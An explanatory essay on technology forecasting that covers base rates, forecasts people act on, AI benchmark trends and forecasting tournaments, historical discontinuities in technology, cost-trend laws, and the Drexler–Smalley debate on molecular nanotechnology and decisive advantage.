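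Survivorship bias is hardest to correct when the event would have killed everyone who could record it. Any living observer will find that humanity has never gone extinct, whether the risk was high or low, so that record is less reassuring than it appears. Evidence that does not depend on our survival, such as how often large asteroids have struck the moon, is more useful.

### People act on the forecast

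In the 1990s, engineers warned that many computers stored only the last two digits of the year and would treat 2000 as 1900. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong on January 1, 2000. Some of that spending was probably unnecessary, but people also prevented some of the predicted failures by acting on the warnings.

When people heed a warning and prevent the harm, their actions affect the base rate as well as the original forecast. Someone who lists technological scares will be tempted to record the year 2000 problem as a false alarm. With enough cases like this, the base rate of real danger will look low, and people may ignore the next warning. The rate was low partly because people heeded earlier warnings, so it no longer applies once they stop.

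Forecasts can also make themselves come true. If enough customers expect a bank to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Moore's law probably lasted as long as it did partly because chipmakers and their suppliers treated it as a timetable, and each invested assuming the others would keep up.

When people might act on a forecast and change the outcome, the forecaster can state what response the forecast assumes. If a repair campaign succeeded, the forecast "a tenth of these systems will fail" would be wrong, but "if nobody repairs the software, a tenth of these systems will fail" could still be right. Astronomers don't need to do this for eclipses, because a forecast doesn't affect the moon's motion, but people forecasting technologies usually should.

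### How experienced forecasters did on AI

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted how well AI would do on two tests. One was MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions. The forecasters expected the best system to score about 13% by mid-2022, but it scored about 50%. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), they underestimated progress again in a follow-up contest for 2023, and AI experts underestimated it even more.

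The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much larger test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. It brought together 89 superforecasters, who had done exceptionally well in earlier tournaments, and 80 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants made their own forecasts, then debated them in groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organizers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and everyone debated again and submitted new forecasts. Most participants spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

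By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. But both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. In July 2025 AI systems achieved a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high-school students. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Across that question and three others about AI tests, the superforecasters had given what happened an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

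Superforecasters are known for starting from base rates, so these results fit the idea that base rates fail when a process speeds up. But they don't test it directly, because the institute scored people rather than methods. The four AI questions were also closely related, so one mistaken belief about the pace of AI could have made the forecasts wrong on all of them. Forecasters also sometimes expect too much change. Both groups expected cheaper hydrogen and more carbon capture by 2024 than the world actually had.

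A single tournament also can't show how quickly forecasters change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) has since assembled a panel of 339 experts in computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy, and surveys them about once a month. Repeated surveys can reveal whether experts adjust their forecasts when the evidence changes or only after the outcome is obvious.

The case of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, suggests that forecasters can be slow to adjust when a base rate fails. An Anthropic employee working with the company's Claude models proved it in November 2026. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, quotes Yudkowsky's remark that only a week earlier, forecasters still expected a solution in 2035. They had clearly given up the old base rate, since a half-life of 100 years would have pointed to about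 2126. After months in which other famous problems were solved, they had moved most of the way from 2126 to the correct date, but they were still off by nine years.

### How much evidence should it take?

Most claims that this time is different are wrong, so these failures don't justify dropping a base rate whenever a new case feels special. In *This Time Is Different* (2009), the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff examined eight centuries of financial crises. They found that investors and governments had repeatedly explained why the old rules no longer applied to them, often shortly before a crash.

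Someone who wants to set a base rate aside should be able to say what produced it and show that the cause has changed. Kahneman's curriculum committee could not do this, so the old base rate still applied. It was possible in mathematics, where the old rate depended on how many capable people were working on the problems, and by 2026 software could do the same work.

The evidence for the change should also be independent of the forecast it supports. Litt (2026), in *A beginning for mathematics*, recalls that three years earlier AI systems could not reliably add two numbers, and that two years later they had reached the Olympiad's gold-medal standard. Anyone could check those results before AI systems began solving famous problems. A company's prediction that its product will transform an industry is much weaker evidence, because companies whose products failed made similar predictions. It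 helps to ask whether the argument would have seemed just as convincing in past cases that turned out to be ordinary.

Recent outcomes can then confirm the break surprisingly fast. Take someone who gives only a 1% chance that the top 100 problems have started to fall ten times as quickly as before. The old rate predicts 0.058 solutions a month and the faster one 0.58. If k problems fall in the next month, the odds in favor of the faster rate are multiplied by:

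10ᵏ × e^(−0.52)

One solution raises the probability from 1% to about 6%, two raise it to 38%, and three raise it to 86%. One very unusual month would therefore be enough to persuade a strong skeptic. But if all three solutions came from the same technique, they should count as closer to one solution, and the probability would be closer to 6%. The skeptic also has to choose the top 100 in advance, because with enough fields to look at, there will always be one with a remarkable month.

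Even strong evidence of a break doesn't establish the new rate. A forecaster who repeated the latest figure, as the second bakery forecaster did, would predict that another 32 of the top 100 problems will be solved in the next six months. The remaining 68 may be harder, since AI systems have presumably tried many of them already and failed, but the systems are also improving. Someone forecasting how many will be solved by next summer has data from only one unusual half-year, and should give a much wider range than was needed in 2020.

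## How often does a technology depart from its past trend?

The rush of proofs in 2026 broke sharply with the past, but a forecaster can't judge from one case how often to expect such breaks. AI Impacts, which compiled the list of conjectures, has looked for similar breaks across the history of technology, from the pyramids to chess programs. The group wanted to know whether AI was likely to improve in sudden leaps, and hoped to get a base rate from older technologies.

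### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) began with a search for inventions that might have caused a sudden advance, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin, a machine that removes the seeds from cotton. For each one, the researchers chose something to measure, such as how much cotton a person could clean in a day, and collected historical figures. They then estimated how fast the figure had been improving before each new data point and calculated how many years of progress at that rate the new figure represented.

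In their example, a technology is at 600 units and improving by two units a year. Five years later, a new development reaches 800. That 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took only five, so the discontinuity is 200/2 − 5 = 95 years.

The researchers recorded every discontinuity of more than ten years and called those of more than a century large. They judged a discontinuity robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new figure fell well outside any plausible continuation of it. The table gives the results for 38 trends.

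| | Over 10 years | Over 100 years | Over 100 years and robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trends with at least one | 20 | 15 | 12 |
| Discontinuities | 88 | 39 | 14 |
| Events that caused them | 63 | 29 | 10 |

The ten events in the last column are the Pyramid of Djoser in Egypt; the *Great Eastern*, a steamship about five times as heavy as any before it; the first two working telegraph cables across the Atlantic; the first non-stop transatlantic flight; the Paris Gun, which Germany used to shell Paris in the First World War; the George Washington Bridge in New York; nuclear weapons; the intercontinental missile; and a ceramic that conducts electricity without resistance at far higher temperatures than earlier materials did.

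Some of these jumps came from gradual progress that people missed because they were tracking the wrong measure. Grace (2020) notes in *Discontinuous progress in history* that planes got steadily faster after 1903, but could not set a transatlantic speed record until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. When two pilots made the crossing in 1919, they averaged about four times the speed of the fastest ocean liner. Missiles produced a similar jump in 1957, and Grace thinks anyone following rocket speeds could have seen it coming.

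### The answer depends on the measure

Over about a thousand years, chemists raised the power of explosives per unit of weight from roughly half that of TNT to roughly twice. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by weight, a jump equal to about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar, although its cost data were poor.

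The first Atlantic telegraph cable was also a huge advance only by some measures. It took 16 hours to send 98 words, which was far faster than a ship for a short message, but a ship was faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words.

The choice of curve can matter just as much. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time if we expect the size of ships to grow by a steady amount or a steady percentage. But warships, which AI Impacts used for comparison, had been growing at an accelerating pace, and the curve that best describes this growth shrinks the discontinuity to 11 or 13 years. That curve would have been a ridiculous forecast, because it implies that ships would become infinitely large in the late 1860s. In fact, about 40 years passed before anyone built a ship bigger than the *Great Eastern*.

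Famous inventions often caused no large jump ahead of the earlier trend. Penicillin did not put the decline in American syphilis deaths more than ten years ahead of its trend, partly because treatment was already improving quickly. The ratings of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018 also never jumped that far ahead. The same is true of the error rate in the image-recognition contest that the neural network AlexNet won in 2012, but the earlier trend there covered only two years, so it is weak evidence of what normal progress was.

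Jumps were much more common in what Grace calls product features, such as the size of a ship or the height of a building. These 16 trends averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. This may be because few people were trying to maximize these features for their own sake. Shipowners mostly want to carry cargo cheaply, and the *Great Eastern*, which never filled its holds, was bad at that. When many people are already working to improve something, they have probably found most of the easy gains, which leaves less room for one project to leap ahead. Grace raises this explanation as a question and has not tested it.

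A critic of this kind of research objected that a smooth trend can mean very little to people who weren't following it. European ships improved gradually, but the Aztecs saw none of the earlier models. A smooth trend therefore doesn't guarantee smooth effects, but it can still be useful to forecasters, who do follow it.

### How common are jumps?

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large, robust discontinuity. AI Impacts went looking for trends that seemed likely to jump, so this share can't be applied to technologies in general, and the group treats its figures as a loose upper bound. The bound is loose partly because the group examined only a short stretch of some trends and may have missed jumps outside it.

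A jump at some point in a technology's history is also much more likely than a jump in any particular decade. On average, each trend had 0.001 large, robust discontinuities a year. If that rate is constant, a trend has about a 1% chance of such a discontinuity in any ten years.

The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, whose editors had presumably not been thinking about discontinuities. After reading about each one, Sempere judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably did not. Twelve technologies, or 24% of the list, had discontinuities that seemed big. Sempere guessed that a third of these would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, leaving four technologies in 50, or 8%.

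This sample is more representative, but the judgments are rougher, because Sempere mostly relied on Wikipedia articles and did not collect a series of measurements for each technology. A researcher from AI Impacts replied that the group had investigated eight of the 50. Sempere had rated seven of those eight as plausibly big discontinuities, but AI Impacts had found jumps in only three. All three were large and robust, so Sempere's guess of a third was reasonable. The figure for technologies in general is probably closer to 8% than to 32%, though "aviation" or "printing" covers many separate trends, and a jump in any one of them is less likely than a jump somewhere in the group.

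Fifteen of AI Impacts' trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. The record temperature for superconductors, materials that conduct electricity without resistance, rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the new ceramic and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace suggests that a discontinuity may be a sign of further fast progress, but calls this a quick observation that needs checking. Fast progress does not always follow. Pyramid builders went from 13 metres to 146.5 in about a century, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly 4,000 years.

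### Testing the trends themselves

If large jumps are fairly rare, extending a past trend should often give a good forecast. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested this in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), using the costs of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. They used hindcasting, which means fitting a formula to the data up to some past date and comparing its forecasts with what happened next.

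They tried six formulas. The two most successful were a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a steady percentage each year, and Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed for airplanes in 1936. In Wright's law, cost depends on x, the total number of units that people have ever made:

Moore's law: cost = B × e^(−mt)

Wright's law: cost = B × x^(−w)

Here t is time, and B, m and w are constants that differ between technologies. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. A formula that combined the two fitted the past well, but its forecasts had large, erratic errors, so Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison.

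The two laws perform similarly because production usually grows exponentially. If cumulative production x grows at a rate g, Moore's law turns into Wright's law with w = m/g. Suppose the cost of a battery falls by 7% a year while the total number ever made doubles every three years. Each doubling then lowers the cost by about 20%, and nobody can tell from these figures whether the cause is experience or the passage of time. The two laws give different forecasts when production slows down, because only Wright's law then predicts that costs will fall more slowly.

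Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how far wrong such forecasts are likely to be. In their version of Moore's law, the logarithm of the cost changes each year by an average amount plus a random shock, and later years don't undo the shock. The forecaster starts from the latest cost and continues at the average past rate. If K is the typical size of a shock and the forecaster has m yearly changes to learn from, the average squared error after τ years is roughly:

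K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term grows because shocks accumulate. The second grows faster because any error in the forecaster's estimate of the average rate is repeated every year. The table applies the formula to a technology with shocks of about 10% a year. A figure of 1.5 means that the cost forecast will typically be too high or too low by a factor of 1.5.

| Years ahead | With 5 years of data | With 16 years of data |
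|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 1.37 | 1.29 |
| 10 | 1.73 | 1.50 |
| 20 | 2.72 | 1.96 |

Farmer and Lafond tested a formula for how forecast errors grow with time, using 6,391 hindcasts for 53 technologies that looked up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, because a good or bad year tends to be followed by another like it. A version of the formula that allows for this fitted well. The data included several structural breaks, but these were not big or common enough to ruin the forecasts.

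The test has one weakness that favors trends. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and removed 13 that had shown no clear improvement over their whole record, including nuclear power, whose cost had risen. Someone forecasting halfway through the record would not have known which ones to remove. So the results show that technologies which improve tend to do so at a fairly steady rate, but they are weaker evidence of which technologies will improve.

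Solar panel prices have since provided a real test of Farmer and Lafond's forecast. The price was $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013, and they expected it to keep falling by about 10% a year, with a 5% chance that it would be no lower in 2030 than in 2013. Their trend implied about $0.30 in 2023. The actual price that year was $0.26, according to *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026).

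Baumgärtner and Farmer also show why extrapolating a total cost can mislead. The cost of wind turbines has fallen by about 4% a year, but the other costs of building a wind farm, such as installation and permits, have not fallen. As turbines get cheaper, these other costs make up more of the total. They therefore expect the cost of wind power to approach a floor of about $35 per megawatt-hour, while solar power, where both kinds of cost have been falling, drops to about $8 by 2050. If wind and solar capacity kept growing at the current rate, the two would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036, so growth has to slow before then. Under Wright's law, slower growth raises the solar forecast for 2050 to between $12 and $15.

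A trend can also speed up. *From Sputnik to Starship*, a study of space launch costs, finds that they follow Wright's law closely but have fallen by more with each doubling since about 2010.

### How have long-range forecasts done?

Forecasters often have no measurements to extrapolate from and must judge whether an invention will exist by a certain date. A famous attempt is *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, which lists 100 innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. In 2002 Richard Albright asked eight experts to rate the forecasts, and they judged about 45% accurate (Muehlhauser 2016, *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*). The best forecasts included widespread business use of computers and satellite broadcasts to people's homes, while the worst included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

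Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the forecasts, so they seem to have been very overconfident. Muehlhauser doubts that they only meant most of the innovations had a good chance, because they listed less likely innovations separately and were willing to give some of those odds of five to one, or 83%. The main list should then have done better than 83%. It is harder to say whether 45% shows any skill, since nobody asked other informed people in 1967 to assess the same 100 ideas.

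In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Muehlhauser later looked for better evidence about forecasts of ten years or more. He found little, because most old forecasts are too vague to score, lack probabilities, or have no simple method to compare them with. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to check (the true figure was about 370). But a 1964 forecast that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use by 1988 could be right or wrong, depending on what counts as reliable. Muehlhauser also paid for a new study of long-range forecasts, but had trouble learning much from it.

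Later assessments of technology forecasts have mostly been unfavorable. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*, note that actual cost and performance too often fall outside the range experts forecast. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* finds that MIT's magazine *Technology Review* did poorly at predicting breakthroughs. The paper suggests that the magazine focused too much on new science, and that forecasters would do better to look for components that have been improving rapidly for years, as computer chips had.

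*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) tested experts and two trend formulas, Moore's and Wright's laws, on the same task of forecasting the 2019 costs of six energy technologies. The formulas' forecasts were closer to the actual costs than the experts' were. But both underestimated progress for almost every technology, and Meng and colleagues think this was probably because new policies and market forces had changed the whole energy sector.

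### AI trends in late 2026

Extending past trends has also underestimated AI progress, though the size of the error depends on when the trend starts. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests of AI systems into one scale. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, although the early figures are uncertain. The best model in April 2024 scored about 128, so the old trend would have reached about 148 by November 2026. Epoch AI's newsletter that month reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, more than three years ahead of the old trend.

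The newer trend was much more accurate. Epoch AI calculates that scores have risen 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. One of those models scored 137. Adding 14 points a year to that score gives 161 for June 2026, when the best model scored 162. It gives 167 for November, which puts Claude Fable 5.2 about half a year ahead of the trend.

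METR, an organization that tests AI models, estimates how long software tasks take a skilled person, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that in METR's original data this length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. At the start of 2026, the longest measured was about five hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher calculates that the old trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, and says their own forecasts from only a month earlier were already much too conservative.

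People disagree about how much faster the new trend is. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds a 40% acceleration in October 2024, which would mean a doubling every five months, or growth of about fivefold a year. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a LessWrong post, estimates growth at tenfold a year, up from 3.3-fold, but predicts that it will slow in 2026 or 2027 as one source of rapid gains runs out.

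METR's tests may not be able to settle whether AI has departed from its past trend. In May 2026, METR added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because the tests contain too few long tasks. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. If time horizons had kept doubling every seven months, they would have reached only about nine hours by May, so the warning suggests that the best models were already well ahead of the trend.

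None of this comes close to a ten-year discontinuity on Epoch AI's index. But the count of famous math problems rose more in six months than in the previous 34 years, which is a jump of more than 33 years by AI Impacts' method. AI systems may have improved fairly steadily until they were good enough for research mathematics, much as planes improved for 16 years before one could cross the Atlantic.

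## Did nanotechnology follow the precedents it was compared with?

In the 1980s, people forecasting machines that would build things molecule by molecule argued from physics and analogies. Nobody had built such a machine, so they had no data like the years of test scores that forecasters now use to extend AI trends. Enough time has passed to compare many of the 1980s forecasts with events.

The engineer K. Eric Drexler started the discussion with *Engines of Creation* (1986). The book described assemblers, devices smaller than a living cell that would hold reactive molecules in exact positions so that they bonded where the designer wanted. An assembler could build almost any stable structure, including another assembler. In *Nanosystems* (1992), a technical book, Drexler replaced these replicators with a desktop factory. Its smallest devices would join molecules into parts, and conveyors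 would carry the parts to larger devices, which would join them into products big enough to pick up. Drexler calls this molecular manufacturing.

Drexler expected such a factory to be very productive because small machines have less distance to cover. If a robot arm swings through a metre in one second, an arm a million times smaller, moving at the same speed, completes its swing in a millionth of a second. It can therefore process its own weight in material a million times as often. In *Engines of Creation 2.0* (2006), he estimated that a ten-kilogram factory could make ten kilograms of products within hours, for little more than the price of the raw materials. A square metre of solar panel would cost about one cent.

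### The ribosome

Drexler (1981), in *Molecular engineering*, says he is arguing from close analogies, not mathematical proof. He points out that people would accept that a zirconium clock is possible without waiting for a design, because clocks made of other metals work.

Drexler's main precedent was the living cell. A ribosome, the structure that makes a cell's proteins, links amino acids into a chain in the order set by genetic instructions. Drexler made a table pairing parts of ordinary machinery with molecules that do similar jobs. Collagen serves as a cable, some bacteria have a rotary motor that turns their tails, and enzymes clamp reacting molecules in place. Since cells already contain most of what a factory needs, he concluded that engineers could build power-driven machines out of molecules too.

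The ribosome proves that a machine made of molecules can follow instructions and build other molecules, much as birds proved that something heavier than air can fly. It is weaker evidence for Drexler's desktop factory. A ribosome repeats one kind of reaction with about 20 building blocks. It works in water, relies on random motion to deliver the next amino acid, and produces a flexible chain that folds up by itself. The factory would have to carry out many kinds of reaction, often in a vacuum, and build large, rigid objects.

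Drexler planned to cross this gap in two stages. Engineers would first learn to design proteins and make simple machines from them, and those machines would then build a second generation out of stiffer materials that didn't need water. The cell is a good precedent for the first stage, but nothing in nature has carried out the second. Drexler replied that nature has no wheeled animals or graphite bones either, because evolution can only produce what can develop in small steps. That is a good reason not to treat the absence of such machines in nature as proof that they are impossible, but it doesn't show that they are possible.

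People still use the argument from nature. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls nature an existence proof that extraordinary physical machines are possible. It adds that ribosomes can indirectly make things other than protein, since they produce the enzymes that help an animal build bone.

### Smalley's fingers

Richard Smalley, a chemist who won a Nobel Prize for discovering a family of hollow carbon molecules, was drawn into nanotechnology by Drexler's first book. But in *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* (Scientific American, 2001), he wrote that Drexler's robots would never arrive.

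Smalley gave two reasons. The first, which he called the fat fingers problem, was that a machine adding an atom to a structure would also have to control all the atoms nearby, because each affects how the others bond. This would take many fingers, and since the fingers are made of atoms too, they would not all fit into a space about a nanometre wide. The second, the sticky fingers problem, was that the atom would often bond to a finger and not come off.

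Drexler answered in an open letter, and *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) contains the exchange that followed. Drexler said he had never proposed such fingers. Enzymes and ribosomes don't need them, because the atoms in a molecule stay attached to their neighbors while the machine positions the whole molecule.

Smalley replied that if the machine worked like an enzyme, it would need water and couldn't make anything that water destroys. Living things can't make a crystal of silicon, or steel, or most of the other materials modern technology depends on. Drexler answered that his factory would contain no enzymes. It would bring chosen molecules together in the right position and keep others apart, which would prevent most unwanted reactions. Smalley objected that pushing two molecules together would usually produce the wrong reaction, and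 that the reactions that worked reliably would make "a very, very short list".

Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, since none of his designs used them. Smalley's last point was stronger, but it concerns how many reactions will work, which only experiments can settle. Researchers had already done some. The National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006) describes how researchers used the tip of a scanning microscope to carry out every step of a simple reaction, and others removed single hydrogen atoms from a silicon surface and put phosphorus atoms in chosen places. None of this needed enzymes or water, but it was very slow, and the researchers first had to prepare their surfaces and tips by ordinary chemistry.

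In 2008 a British research council gave the physicist Philip Moriarty a grant to test whether a microscope tip could build diamond structures, as Drexler's colleagues had proposed. Moriarty's group learned to flip pairs of silicon atoms by pushing on them, but built nothing out of diamond. So Smalley's list has at least a few entries, but it is still short.

The two men also relied on different source cases, Smalley on chemistry in a living cell and Drexler on a factory. Drexler traced his approach to a 1959 talk by the physicist Richard Feynman, who had imagined machines building smaller machines. Kay and Leigh (2015), in *Rise of the Molecular Machines*, quote another passage from that talk, in which Feynman expected new kinds of forces at the atomic level and thought manufacturing there would be "quite different".

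### Control like a computer's

Drexler told Smalley that the machines he proposed could join molecules about a million times a second, as reliably as a computer flips its switches. A computer is reliable partly because each switch corrects small errors in its input. If the voltage for a one arrives slightly too low, the switch still outputs a one at full voltage, so small errors don't build up.

Chemistry has something similar, because two atoms either bond or don't, and one carbon atom is as good as another. But if a molecule bonds in the wrong place, the next step does not correct it. Suppose a machine makes errors independently at a rate e, and a product takes N steps. The chance of a perfect product is then:

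(1 − e)ᴺ

With one error in 10,000 steps, which is good for a ribosome, a product that takes 1,000 steps comes out perfect about 90% of the time. One that takes 100,000 steps comes out perfect less than once in 20,000 attempts. A machine making such a product therefore has to find its mistakes and either fix them or discard the faulty parts. Cells do this when they copy DNA, and Drexler cited an error rate of about one in 10¹¹ for some cells. Even at that rate, a ten-kilogram block of carbon built one atom at a time would contain about five million billion errors, so the design would have to tolerate them. Drexler planned for this, and engineers routinely design systems that tolerate errors, but nobody has shown that a dry molecular machine can find and remove its mistakes as a cell does.

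In 2006 Drexler used computers for a different analogy. Fifty years earlier, he wrote, people would have laughed at the idea that one machine could replace a typewriter, a television, a pinball machine and a library. A computer does this by arranging bits in different patterns, and he expected a nanofactory to make almost anything by arranging the building blocks of matter.

The computer can replace all those machines because they all handle information, and storing a bit takes the same steps whether it belongs to a song or a letter. Atoms are less interchangeable than bits. A method for adding carbon to diamond may be useless for adding copper to a wire, so each new material might need new tools and new chemistry. A factory that worked only with carbon could make many useful things, but the analogy gives no reason to expect one machine to make nearly everything.

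The comparison is sounder when both cases involve information. In *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, Kurzweil describes a plan to control trillions of assemblers by sending them all the same instruction at once, as some computers do with their processors. No assembler would need to store the whole program, and people could stop the assemblers from copying themselves by switching off the source of the instructions.

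### Transistors and leaves

*Engines of Creation* also warned that artificial replicators might crowd out living ones. Early transistor computers soon beat the most advanced vacuum-tube ones because they had better components, and Drexler argued that even early artificial replicators could beat the most advanced organisms for the same reason.

The history is about right. According to PBS's *The First Transistorized Computer*, the transistors of 1954 were smaller and faster than tubes, used hardly any power and needed no time to warm up. They cost $20 each, compared with $1 for a tube, but still replaced tubes. But transistors only had to be better at switching, because engineers designed the rest of the computer around them, factories made them and customers paid for the electricity. A replicator in the wild would have to find its own energy and materials, repair itself and reproduce without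 help.

A good solar panel turns more than 20% of the sunlight that falls on it into electricity, while a typical crop stores about 1% as plant matter. The panel is a far better component, but it hasn't crowded out grass, because it can't make another panel. A machine that could do everything a plant does, more efficiently, might well spread, but the transistor analogy gives no reason to think anyone can build one.

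Drexler later played down this danger. In 2006 he wrote that sensibly designed replicators would be harmless because they would depend on specially prepared materials, and that there was no need to build tiny self-replicating machines.

### Gradual spread or a sudden lead?

Even a nanofactory confined to a desktop could upset the balance of power if one country had it first. In 2008 Yudkowsky asked whether nanotechnology would develop gradually and in many countries, as computers had, or more like the atomic bomb, which only the United States had for a few years.

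People have used computers to design better computers for decades, but no country has turned an early lead into control of the world. Yudkowsky argued that this was because no single group does all the work of improving computers. He gave the example of Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who hoped that better tools for thinking would help people create still better tools. A company that used Engelbart's tools would still have to buy its chips from Intel and its power from an electric utility. It couldn't improve the chips or make the electricity cheaper, and its suppliers would sell the same things to its rivals.

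A full nanofactory could make its own solar cells, take raw materials from its surroundings and build more nanofactories. Its owner could use every improvement to upgrade the factory itself. Yudkowsky guessed that even the Soviet Union could not have taken over the world with a modern computer sent back to 1950, because the Soviets could not have made more computers like it. He thought they might have succeeded with a nanofactory and a library of designs.

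How much a lead is worth depends on how fast the factories multiply. If they double in number every d days, a group that starts L days before its rivals will have this many times as many factories as they do:

2^(L/d)

A week's lead gives the leader 128 times as many machines as its rivals if the machines double in number every day, but only 1.18 times as many if they double every 30 days, in which case the rivals have little to fear.

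Yudkowsky then gave reasons why this might not happen. Replication can be partial, so a country might not acquire it all at once. By the time one country's machines could copy themselves from raw dirt, others would probably have machines that copied themselves from prepared materials, and everyone would still have their nuclear missiles.

Arithmetic supports only part of this. Suppose a machine costs $1 million if people make all its parts, and any parts it makes itself are free. If it makes a fraction f of its parts, $1 million buys 1/(1 − f) machines.

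| Share of its own parts the machine makes | Machines for $1 million |
|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 99% | 100 |
| 100% | No limit from the cost of parts |

Most of the gain from self-replication comes at the very end. If machines go from making none of their own parts to making half, their number only doubles, while the last 1% removes the limit set by the supply of outside parts. Energy, raw materials and space would then become the limits. Partial replication gives rivals time to catch up.

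Yudkowsky's other reason was that design takes a lot of work. A country with a million nanofactories still can't make weapons without designs for them. He thought *Nanosystems* was properly cautious except about debugging, because Drexler assumed that any part that failed would fail immediately, visibly and without side effects. People already have complete control over every bit in a computer, but it still takes millions of programmers to make the bits do anything useful.

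This protection might disappear if the designers could be copied too. Yudkowsky imagined brain emulations, or people running as software, working at 10,000 times human speed. A team that had them 50 minutes before anyone else would gain almost a year of research. He said he didn't believe the details of this story. He concluded only that races become less stable as the competitors depend less on the outside world, and he accepted that such a world might still survive, as the world with nuclear missiles has so far.

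One reader was more than 90% confident that the first machines able to copy themselves completely would do so only in carefully controlled conditions. If that prediction was right, nanotechnology would be more like computers, because a factory that needs a clean room and purified chemicals still depends on whoever supplies them.

Another reader objected to the history, claiming that Colossus, a codebreaking computer the British built during the Second World War, had made the whole German navy almost worthless. This reader had the wrong machine, since Colossus helped to read the German high command's teleprinter messages, and other machines worked on the navy's Enigma cipher. But the objection was partly right, because a lead in computing did give one side an important military advantage. The messages helped to show the Allies that Germany had believed false reports about where they would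 land in France. That advantage couldn't grow by itself, because Colossus did nothing to help Britain build better computers. After the war the British dismantled most of the machines and kept them secret, and the United States was soon ahead in computing.

The atomic bomb is also an imperfect example of a decisive lead. A third reader asked whether Panama could have conquered the world if it had been the only country with the bomb in 1945. The United States had only about nine bombs in mid-1946, and its monopoly ended in 1949.

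Yudkowsky's approach was still better than choosing whichever of the two precedents nanotechnology resembled more. He asked what had kept computing power spread out, identified dependence on suppliers as a plausible cause, and then asked whether nanotechnology would share it. He noted that present-day nanotechnology does, because every laboratory buys its equipment and learns from other laboratories.

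### Hanson's five assumptions

Hanson, in *Five Nanotech Social Scenarios*, took the radical forecast apart. Each scenario keeps the assumptions of the ones before and adds another.

| Scenario | New assumption | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic precision | Manufacturers can put some atoms where they want | New products, such as smaller sensors and medical implants |
| General plants | General-purpose factories replace most specialized ones | More varied products that change faster |
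| Local production | Small automated plants in or near homes make most goods | Transport and factory labor almost disappear from costs |
| Over-capacity | Plants are so cheap that they usually sit idle | Design and marketing make up most of a product's cost |
| Self-reproduction | A plant can copy itself in much less than a year | The first owner may gain a large, sudden advantage |

Hanson considered the early scenarios more likely than the later ones, which must be true because each later scenario requires all the assumptions of the earlier ones. If each assumption had a 50% chance of being true given the previous ones, the last scenario would have a probability of 0.5⁵, or about 3%.

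The second step uses the computer analogy. General-purpose computers replaced most specialized signal processors, even though those were faster and used less energy. Computers got cheaper as companies made more of them, and writing a program usually cost less than designing a new device. Hanson expected general-purpose factories to replace specialized ones only if the savings on design and retooling also outweighed the extra time, energy and materials they used.

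Hanson described mature 3D printing as an example of this scenario, and 3D printers have since provided a partial test. Manufacturers now print most custom hearing-aid shells, because every ear is different and retooling for each one would be expensive. They still mold bottles and toy bricks by the million, because molding is much cheaper per item when every item is the same. Hanson therefore seems to have identified the right cause, which still favors specialized factories for most goods.

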